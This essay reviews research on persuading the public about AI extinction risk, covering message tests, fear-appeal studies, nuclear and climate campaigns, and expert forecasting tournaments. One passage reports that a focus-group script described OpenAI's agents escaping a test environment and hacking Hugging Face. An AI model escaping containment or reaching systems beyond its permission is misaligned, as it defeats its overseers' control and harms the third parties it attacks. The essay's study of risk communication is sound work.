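People also underestimate exponential growth. Psychologists have known this since the 1970s, and even educated people who have heard of the bias make the mistake. Suppose AI systems can do tasks that take a person an hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After two years they could do tasks that take 64 hours. Someone who expected an extra hour every four months would predict 7 hours. This bias could easily lead people to doubt that AI risk is urgent. It doesn't explain the views of sceptics who doubt that the doubling will continue, or that the ability to do longer tasks will lead to a takeover. It also doesn't obviously explain why messages about extinction did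 worse than messages about children, since people can understand the claim that AI could kill everyone without projecting a growth curve.

The third explanation is that extinction by AI has no connection with people's own experience. Experiments going back to 1977 show that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. The finding is solid, but it concerns memory, whereas campaigners need people to act. The message test supports this explanation only partly. Jobs and children are familiar, but the strongest response to both themes came from people aged 65 and over with adult children, and many of these respondents must have retired. People without children ranked the children's theme second, so they were evidently thinking about relatives or strangers as well as themselves.

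A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely. Trippenbach and his colleagues cite surveys showing this, but treat them as confirming the psychological barriers. The belief could equally be a considered judgement. Someone who puts the risk near zero will choose another message even if she has no bias, and campaigners who want to change her mind have to give her evidence rather than a different topic.

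### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics of the AI safety movement argue that talk of extinction is so compelling that it draws attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

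They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table gives the average difference between people who read about existential risks and the control group.

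| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
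| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the stories had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three of them would have passed by chance even if none were true, so the adjustment sets a stricter standard. The stories fairly consistently increased belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, but only by about 7 per cent of the five-point scale's range. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger experiment in June.

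In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Fabrizio Gilardi said that people were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. In the ratings, however, people thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones but would be about equally significant. It is odd that the end of humanity scored about the same as biased algorithms, perhaps because a ten-point scale is too short to separate them.

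The experiments measured people's views right after they had read a few headlines, not what newspapers and legislators spend their time on. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, drew this distinction when the paper appeared. He said he had been wrong about both kinds of distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. The distraction hypothesis also did not cover whether talking about present harms makes people forget extinction, which campaigners who lead with jobs need to know.

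### A longer warning

People may need more than headlines to change their views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about AI before and after they read a packet of articles. They tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affected readers' views, and found that it made little difference. To check that a single reading session could change answers at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. That group made up 97 of the 815 people in the final sample.

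Afterwards these 97 people took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, so it measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change. On conventional assumptions, these factors correspond very roughly to average shifts of 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations of people's individual changes.

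The evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers for harm, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. It was inconclusive on whether people changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to extinction. The warning about catastrophe clearly made people gloomier about AI in general, but it is unclear whether it persuaded them of its central claim.

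The result for safety testing is less certain than the result for society. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after, but different questions about testing, so some of the shift on testing could reflect the wording. Their analysis of this group also compared people only with themselves, so it has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after study.

### From belief to action

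These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can believe that AI might cause extinction without being very concerned about it, be concerned without ranking it above their rent, and rank it highly without ever writing to a politician. Headlines and articles about catastrophe seem to raise belief and concern a little. The Seismic Foundation's survey suggests that concern is common but ranks low among people's priorities, and its message test measured willingness to act. An extinction story can therefore make readers more worried even if they would rather sign a petition about children. These findings also don't refute Soares's case for being blunt with lawmakers, who can act on a concern that their voters rank low.

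People also predict their own behaviour badly. When researchers asked people what kind of climate message would motivate them, they said a gentle, polite one. But the London School of Economics reports that urgent messages telling people what to do worked better in a social media trial with 350,000 people. Someone who picks a message about jobs as the most compelling of four may not sign anything when a campaigner asks her to.

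Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a test in March 2026 that came closer to measuring action. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to do something about them. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction came last in both countries, which strengthens the case against leading with it. But job losses, which ranked first in an American test that left out environmental harms, scored well below those harms in Britain, so campaigners can't assume that the same messages will work best everywhere.

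Advocates don't have to choose a single subject. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which Americans heard first about jobs, data centres and harm to children, and then about catastrophe. In the first round, the script supported the section on catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible.

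The comparison is suggestive at best. Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, and no group heard about catastrophe first, so nobody knows whether the order mattered. People in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which may be the most useful finding for campaigners. The six included government safety tests and a compulsory off switch, but not a ban on superintelligence.

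### The charge of propaganda

If people will support safety tests for the sake of their children, a campaigner might decide never to mention extinction. Andrew Ng, who in 2023 accused large AI companies of stoking fear, thinks this is dishonest. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he wrote that he respected people who sincerely worried about extinction, although he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to organisations that were "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". His example was a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's.

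Ng described the practice fairly accurately. In its funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab promised evidence that campaigners and funders could "use immediately" to turn passive concern into active participation. But testing messages is normal in politics, and health departments do it before they tell people to get vaccinated. It becomes a problem when a group uses the results to choose which concerns to claim, rather than how to explain the concerns it already has. A safety group would deserve Ng's criticism if it had never mentioned the environment and began to campaign about water the week after environmental harms topped an index. Habryka had much the same suspicion about ControlAI's deepfake campaign.

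Ng compared the result to the fear of nuclear power, which he said oil companies had spent years encouraging. As a result, he said, the world burned dirtier fuels and millions of people died early from air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths by 2009, so building more reactors could have prevented many more. But people also turned against nuclear power because of the Chernobyl accident and the cost of reactors, not only because of propaganda. The analogy also works only if fears about AI are similarly overblown, which is the point in dispute. Ng was campaigning too, since he used the same letter to support a federal law that would override state limits on AI development.

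The advocates' best defence is that the harms are real. Ng himself wrote that warfare, the environment, lost jobs and children's welfare all deserve serious attention. People often support a law for several reasons, and they don't have to list them all in every speech. A campaigner who fears both extinction and mass unemployment can honestly talk about unemployment to a trade union. But she is manipulating the union if she privately expects few job losses, or if she hides her main aim because she knows the union would leave if it found out. Union members who want a share of the AI companies' profits might be angry to learn that their ally wants those companies to stop. The sequence that Engagious tested avoids this problem because it starts with present harms and then moves on to the campaigners' other fears.

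The policies a message leads to matter as much as people's motives for supporting them. Trippenbach and his colleagues argued that anger about chatbot suicides could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also help to prevent a catastrophe. Policies to protect children overlap reasonably well with policies to prevent extinction, since inspectors who check whether a chatbot encourages suicide could later check whether it deceives the people supervising it. The overlap is much smaller for jobs, the theme that won the American test. Audits don't save anyone's job, and a safe and reliable AI system might replace more workers than an erratic one. Slowing the development of more capable systems would help with both job losses and the risk of extinction, but a campaigner who tells call-centre workers that an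 audit law will protect their jobs is misleading them, even if her concern for them is sincere.

### Allies and the laws they want

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* sets out the political argument for a broad coalition. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres can attract crowds that conversations about extinction never will. He argues that Congress will eventually pass laws on AI, and that they will reflect the demands of whoever has organised. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but believes that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

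Anton Leicht fears that a campaign that takes up everyone's grievances would become an "omnicause" and drop extinction, and he thinks the demands that rally a crowd often make poor policy. He also worries that a popular movement would embarrass the more expert organisations, and Sherman's career gives some support to this. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

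Trippenbach and his colleagues agree with Leicht that a popular movement devoted only to AI safety would be a mistake, but they think a broader one could work. They compare it to environmentalism, which brought together people concerned about air quality, wildlife and energy. They also concede that a broader movement might stall after winning age limits for chatbots or a symbolic ban. Local campaigns against data centres have a similar weakness, since residents who block one may protect their water supply, but the company can build elsewhere and train the same model there.

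Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is a hopeful precedent. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a great deal of self-harm material on social media, killed herself in 2017, and her father's campaign helped bring about the Act. It went well beyond self-harm and gave a regulator wide powers over online platforms. But extending protection from one kind of harmful content to others is a shorter step than going from children's chatbots to the control of superintelligence.

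California passed separate laws in 2025 on companion chatbots and on catastrophic risk (SB 53). Public concern about chatbots may have helped SB 53, but legislators still had to pass both laws. A coalition built around protecting children would have to stay together to win a law on catastrophic risk, and parents may see no reason to keep campaigning once they have a chatbot law.

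## Fear messages in nuclear and climate campaigns

Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change also had to decide how much to say about catastrophe. Decades of research on the effects of frightening messages provide far more evidence than the few tests on AI. However, most of the experiments concern smoking, vaccines and other personal health risks, so their findings need some care when applied to a danger that nobody can avert alone.

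### Dread and unfamiliarity

Experts tend to rank risks by how many people they kill in an average year. In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that the public uses other criteria. They asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary, whether the harm was immediate and whether one accident could kill many people. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic described two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, that accounted for most of the differences in how people rated the hazards. People dread a hazard if they feel unable to control it, it could kill many people at once, or some people bear the risk while others get the benefit. They find it unfamiliar if it is new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do its harm.

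Bicycles and home swimming pools scored low on both dread and unfamiliarity. People dreaded handguns but understood them, and found saccharin unfamiliar but not very frightening. Nuclear fallout and DNA technology scored high on both.

The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. When Slovic's team asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first and experts ranked it twentieth. The two groups disagreed partly about what "risk" means. Nuclear power killed few people in a normal year but could conceivably kill thousands in a bad one, and giving that possibility extra weight is not a miscalculation.

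An AI takeover should score high on both dimensions. But most people know AI as a program that answers questions and drafts letters, which they use voluntarily and can switch off. That puts it much closer to the bicycle than to fallout. Campaigners therefore have to convince people that a product they like could become something they would dread, which opponents of nuclear weapons never had to do.

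### Witte's model

Frightening people does not reliably make them act. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, tried to explain why in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), which introduced the extended parallel process model. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied it to public hazards and used skin cancer as an example:

1. A person first judges the threat, meaning how serious the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If she thinks skin cancer is trivial or won't affect her, she stops there and does nothing.
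2. If she feels threatened, she judges whether anything can be done. This depends on whether sunscreen works (response efficacy) and whether she is able to use it properly (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't tell her, she relies on what she already believes.
3. If she thinks she can avert the danger, she tries to control it, and packs sunscreen for the beach.
4. If she thinks she can't, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating her.

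The size of the threat determines how strongly people react, and their confidence in the remedy determines whether they act or give up. Witte described a "critical point" at which the threat starts to outweigh that confidence. Suppose someone's confidence is 6 out of 10. Raising the threat from 3 to 5 should make her more likely to act, but raising it to 8 should make her give up. If this is right, a campaigner can ruin a successful message by making it more frightening.

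Witte used radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, as an example of a threat where people stop at the first step. In 1988 the American authorities advised about 80 million households to test for it. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but most people assumed that their own homes had less radon than average and did nothing. Reassurance can fail too. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments told people that the reactors in their own countries were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11 per cent wanted to know about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

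Someone who stops at the first step and someone who reaches the fourth both dismiss the warning, so they look the same from the outside. An advocate who assumes that everyone who doubts extinction risk is secretly terrified will offer a remedy to people who simply find the threat implausible.

The model also fits political dangers awkwardly. Witte included angry protests among the ways people living next to a reactor might control their fear. But if only the government can close the reactor, protesting is a way of controlling the danger. She designed her model mainly for people who can protect themselves, for example by using sunscreen, whereas protection from a nuclear war or a hostile superintelligence requires a collective decision.

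### What the pooled experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of fear appeals, combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of *d* = 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This means that about 61 per cent of the people who received the frightening message scored above the average of those who did not. The effect was small and varied a great deal between studies.

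The table shows how the effect differed with the kind of message.

| Message or comparison | Average effect (*d*) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the remedy works or that people can carry it out | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Said neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommended doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommended doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
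| Concerned the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

These results support part of Witte's model. Frightening messages that included efficacy messages were associated with twice the effect of those that didn't, but those without them still worked a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired. Very frightening messages did no better or worse on average than moderately frightening ones, although with only 21 samples a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

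The studies with efficacy messages may have differed from the others in other ways, so experiments that deliberately vary efficacy are more informative. In one of the pooled studies, Godwin Chu (1966) told schoolchildren in Taiwan about parasitic worms and a drug that could treat them. A more frightening description increased acceptance of the drug by *d* = 0.36 when Chu presented the drug as weak, by 0.52 when he presented it as fairly good and by 1.71 when he presented it as highly effective. Few studies have found a difference nearly this large.

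Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people that frightening messages had more influence on intentions and behaviour when people were also told that the remedy works. Telling people that they were capable of carrying it out made no detectable difference. AI campaigners often emphasise how easy it is to help, for example by offering a form that emails your representative in two minutes. These results suggest that they would do better to explain why the email might lead to a law and why the law would make people safer.

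Health campaigners still argue about whether fear changes behaviour. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) applied strict criteria and found eight suitable experiments that measured behaviour. The average effect was 0.11, which they could not distinguish from zero, but it was 0.31 when people also had high efficacy. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one of the studies measured vaccination, and the frightening message made no difference to it.

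Most of the pooled studies never measured fear, so researchers often can't tell whether the messages worked by frightening people or by informing them. Tannenbaum and colleagues also suspected that a warning from a respected institution would work better than one from a company with something to gain, but they could not test this because most of the studies included too little information about the source. This is a serious gap for AI, where much of the dispute concerns the motives of the people giving the warning.

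### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles hit Kansas City and the survivors in a nearby university town slowly die of radiation sickness. Many supporters of a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped both superpowers from building more weapons, expected the film to win them converts, as did many conservatives, who objected to the broadcast.

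William Adams and colleagues (1986) surveyed Americans by telephone shortly before and after the film and found almost no change in their opinions about arms control, defence or President Reagan. Their title called the results "unexpected". Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985) also surveyed people before and after, and tried to separate the film's effect from that of the surrounding news stories and arguments, which reached people who had not watched. They found uneven and mostly modest effects. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak (1985) reported that the film made viewers think more about nuclear war and feel gloomier about surviving one. The film seems to have changed how people pictured a nuclear war more than what they wanted the government to do about it.

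Public opinion had little room to shift, because the nuclear freeze campaign had already persuaded most of the people it was likely to persuade. Polls had shown for over a year that around 70 per cent of Americans favoured a freeze, and in November 1982 voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that put one on the ballot. The campaign had combined frightening accounts of nuclear war with a remedy simple enough to print on a badge.

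The film, by contrast, proposed no remedy. Straight afterwards ABC broadcast a discussion in which George Shultz, the secretary of state, argued that the government's policy of deterrence and negotiated reductions was the way to prevent such a war. A horrified viewer could conclude that America needed a freeze, or that it needed enough missiles to deter any attack. In Witte's terms, the film presented the threat and left each side to add its own efficacy message. A film about AI could divide viewers in the same way, since "we must stop" and "we must get there before China" both start from the belief that the technology is extremely dangerous.

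These surveys are limited because nobody could randomly choose which Americans would watch the film, and people who skipped it heard about it anyway. The surveys could also have missed effects that took years to appear.

Admirers of *The Day After* often credit it with changing Reagan's mind. He watched the film at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing an entire class of missiles. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has said it is a myth that Reagan then sent him a telegram saying the film had played a part.

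Reagan did write the diary entry, but in it he also concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. Two days after the broadcast, the West German parliament voted to accept new American missiles. Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons before he saw the film. That autumn, the Pentagon also briefed him on its war plans, and he learned that a NATO exercise had alarmed the Soviet leadership. The treaty also needed Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The film may well have strengthened a conviction Reagan already held, but nobody can show that the treaty depended on it.

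If *The Day After* did influence Reagan, its effect on him mattered more than its effect on the other 100 million viewers. Soares and ControlAI hope for roughly this kind of influence when they take blunt warnings straight to politicians. It is almost impossible to measure, because a survey can't detect a change in one person and historians can't observe what would have happened without the film.

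### Gloomy messages about climate change

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer asked in "Apocalypse Soon?" (2011) whether dire warnings could make people doubt climate change. They started from the idea that many people need to believe in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve. A catastrophe that will hurt innocent children contradicts this belief, and people can protect the belief by denying the catastrophe.

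In the first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either devastation or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical after reading the dire ending. In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences suggesting that the world is either just or unjust, and then watched alarming videos. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical afterwards than the other group, and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

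Campaigners have often cited the paper as proof that gloomy messages backfire, but its samples are too small to prove this. An experiment that divides 45 people into two groups can reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.85 or more, and very few messages have effects that large. The hopeful article also described solutions, so the first experiment may show the benefit of an efficacy message rather than the harm done by a dire one. The much larger review by Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of backfiring, though it did not examine belief in a just world.

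Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran a far bigger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They compared 11 short interventions with a control condition. One intervention described the consequences of climate change in a way designed to cause negative emotions. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information about it on social media. They also offered people a tedious task, picking out numbers on a screen, and planted trees in return.

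| What the researchers measured | Most effective intervention | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Causing negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Work on the tree-planting task | None | None |

Gloomy messages were by far the best way to get people to share something, which takes only a few seconds. No intervention got people to do more of the tedious work, and several led them to do less. Sharing still helps a campaign somewhat by spreading its message. But organisations usually judge their posts by how often people share them, so they will tend to choose gloomier messages even if these achieve nothing else. The gains also came mostly from people who were not climate sceptics to begin with.

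Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tried to make the future more personal. They gave American parents two accounts of life in 2050, one in which the public had rejected climate policies and one in which it had supported them. A control group read a plain policy document. A second group read letters that a language model had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050. A third read letters that used their own child's name, age and location and were written in the voice of that child as an adult. All the parents then rated a package of climate policies from 1 to 7 and decided whether to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

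The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050 but did not change their support for the policies. Average support was 0.01 points lower than the control group's after the stranger's letters and 0.05 points lower after the child's. Donations were 3 and 4 percentage points higher, respectively, but the confidence intervals ran from 2 points below the control group to about 10 above it, so the letters may have slightly increased giving or done nothing.

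The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and treat it cautiously. If the effect is real, it would help explain the result, because a vivid account of two futures may increase people's concern while reducing their hope of getting the better one.

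The study's exclusions probably favoured the letters. The researchers analysed only the 1,654 parents who had opened both accounts, out of 2,422 who passed their checks. That left 659 people in the control group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the three groups started out about equal in size, roughly 82 per cent of the control group stayed in, but only about 60 per cent of those who got letters did. People who read both letters to the end were probably more patient or more interested in the climate than average, yet the letters still did no better than a policy document.

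In the 63-country study, writing to the future increased policy support more than any other method tested, but only by 2.6 per cent. Reading letters from the future had no effect on American parents. People may find their own reasons more convincing than someone else's, but the two studies differed in too many ways for the contrast to be strong evidence of this.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

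Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) found that people are more likely to doubt a problem if they dislike the proposed remedy, and called this solution aversion. They showed Americans a scientific forecast of how much temperatures would rise. Among Republicans, 22 per cent accepted the forecast when the accompanying remedy was government regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it was free-market technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. The bias appears on both sides of politics, however. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the number of violent burglaries when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

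The Republicans may not have been entirely irrational, even though a bad remedy doesn't make a problem any less real. If people who have always wanted more regulation announce a crisis that requires it, a listener has some reason to discount what they say. The experiment can't fully separate this suspicion from wishful thinking, because readers can also infer something about the proposer's politics from the remedy.

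AI safety advocates have good reason to worry about solution aversion. A libertarian would strongly dislike a worldwide ban that governments enforced with airstrikes, and may therefore find flaws in the argument that AI is dangerous. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same evidence about AI, proposing a ban to one and industry-led safety standards to the other, and asking both how likely a catastrophe is. A difference in their answers would mean that some apparent doubts about the danger come from objections to the remedy.

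Advocates who think only a ban would work can't honestly claim to want something milder, but they can ask people to judge the danger before discussing what to do about it. This has little downside with listeners who dislike regulation, but the fear research suggests that frightened listeners need to hear about a remedy soon after the threat. Advocates can ask a listener which concern he has when they talk one to one, but not when they use a billboard.

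Moral reframing, or arguing for a policy in terms of the listener's values, is another way to reach people with different politics. Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that American environmental campaigns mostly talked about harm and care, which matter especially to liberals. When they gave people a message about pollution contaminating the purity of nature, conservatives' environmental attitudes moved close to those of liberals.

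Few people appeal to their opponents' values without prompting. Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, and only 9 per cent appealed to values that conservatives were more likely to hold. When conservatives tried to persuade liberals to support making English the official language of the United States, only 8 per cent appealed to values that liberals were more likely to hold.

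Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested a related approach outside the laboratory. For a month they ran online advertisements about climate change in two competitive congressional districts, using speakers whom conservatives might trust, including a retired Air Force general and an evangelical Christian climate scientist. Republicans' understanding of climate change improved by several percentage points. The advertisements changed the speakers as well as the arguments, so some of the effect probably came from who was talking. The 63-country study also tested appeals to loyalty and purity among its 11 interventions, but they did not produce the largest gain on any measure.

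Moral reframing, like talking to a trade union about jobs, is honest only if the speaker believes the argument she makes. It can also attract allies with different goals, because a listener who accepts that AI threatens national security may decide that his country should build it first.

### Stating what experts agree on

Climate campaigners often say that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The theory is that most people greatly underestimate this agreement, and that correcting them will change their other beliefs. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2015) called belief in the consensus a "gateway belief". In their model, people who learn about the agreement become more certain that climate change is real and caused by humans, then more worried, and finally more supportive of action.

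Messages about scientific consensus change people's estimates of scientific agreement much more than their belief in the facts. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, and found that the estimates rose by about 0.55 standard deviations and belief by only 0.12. Some of the rise in the estimates must come from people repeating a number they had just read. Still, consensus messages are cheap and true, and they require very little of the listener.

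Fear messages are harder to use in AI campaigns than in nuclear or climate ones because AI experts disagree about the risk. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average estimate of extinction risk was 16.2 per cent, but the median was 5 per cent in most versions of the question. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Advocates can truthfully say that a large share of researchers see at least a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe, but opponents can just as truthfully reply that the typical researcher puts it at 1 in 20 and that some put it near zero.

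Visible disagreement weakens such appeals considerably. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) gave Americans different figures for the proportion of scientists who supported an environmental finding. Even modest dissent reduced support for a policy based on it. Opponents of regulation have long known this, and in the 1950s and 1960s tobacco companies promoted the few scientists who doubted that smoking causes cancer. But the dissent over AI is genuine and includes some of the field's most eminent researchers. An advocate who left them out would be withholding information any listener would want.

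Advocates can still make the narrower claim that many leading researchers take extinction risk seriously. The Center for AI Safety's statement shows this, though its signatories may disagree enormously about how large the risk is. Advocates can also use Chappell's point that even a 1 per cent chance would warrant urgent investigation. This makes the experts' disagreement part of the argument, since people don't need to agree that a bridge will collapse before they inspect it. But the dispute then moves to whether the estimates mean anything, which many sceptics have always thought was the real issue.

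### The lesson for AI

The research gives AI campaigners most reason to follow a warning with a specific remedy and an explanation of why it would work, and little reason to make the warning more frightening. This is harder for them than for health campaigners, because doctors knew that the tetanus vaccine worked before they frightened anyone about tetanus, whereas nobody has tested a treaty on superintelligence. Promising that such a treaty would succeed is as much an exaggeration as inflating the danger. Nuclear campaigners could also refer to photographs of Hiroshima that everyone had seen, and climate scientists can show people decades of temperature records, but the catastrophe that AI safety advocates fear has no precedent and would come from an industry whose products people enjoy using. However, only a few companies can build the most powerful AI systems, and they need specialised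 chips that governments could count. Campaigners can therefore explain that far fewer people would have to change their behaviour than for climate change, without claiming to know that a ban would hold.

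## Expert debates and chatbot conversations with sceptics

Many people who worry about AI believe that sceptics would change their minds if they spent long enough on the arguments, and some sceptics believe the same about people who worry. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, has tested this twice with participants who debated for weeks or months.

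### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The rest were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, they also paid people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

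The specialists and superforecasters did not reach agreement, although Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explained that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to produce it. The median AI specialist's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the estimates were 12 and 2.13 per cent.

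Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Ideal reasoners would be expected to move closer together as they share what they know. The participants may not have done so because people mostly look for evidence that they are right, and do so more freely when the date is too distant for anyone to embarrass them by showing they were wrong. In support of this explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

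That pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. And a sceptic who dismisses a danger in 2100 is as unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast as someone who predicts it.

Some readers, including Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, blamed the format. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them.

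### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute designed its second project partly to answer this criticism. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people to discuss only AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics they chose, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, recruited partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

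The sceptics read the case for AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

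| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

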